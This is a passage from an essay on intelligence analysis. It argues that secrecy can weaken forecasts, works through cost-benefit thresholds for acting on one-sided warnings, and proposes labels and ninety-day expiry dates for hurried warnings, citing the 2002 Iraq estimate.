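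Secrecy can also weaken the reasoning. The 2022 tournament's funders feared that discussing engineered diseases might spread dangerous information, so the organisers left that question out of the main tournament and asked it in a single survey afterwards. The precaution was sensible, but those forecasts did not go through the months of written argument that the others did. A classified panel faces the same problem whenever the people best able to criticise its work lack clearance.

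An analyst who sees signs of an imminent attack should be free to send a one-sided warning at once. Whether officials should act on that warning alone depends on how much the precaution costs. A $5 million precaution that would prevent a $10 billion loss is worth taking if the chance of the loss is above 0.05 percent ($5 million ÷ $10 billion), and even a biased warning may justify believing that it is. A $2 billion precaution against the same loss is worth taking only if the chance is above 20 percent, so officials should hear the other side first.

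The warning should state on its first page that it presents only the case for alarm, who wrote it, and what contrary evidence they did not look for. The hurried 2002 estimate on Iraq had no such label, and it reached Congress with the full authority of a National Intelligence Estimate. A quick warning should also have an expiry date, perhaps ninety days away, by which the office must replace it with a balanced assessment or withdraw it. Otherwise officials may keep quoting it as if someone had since checked it.
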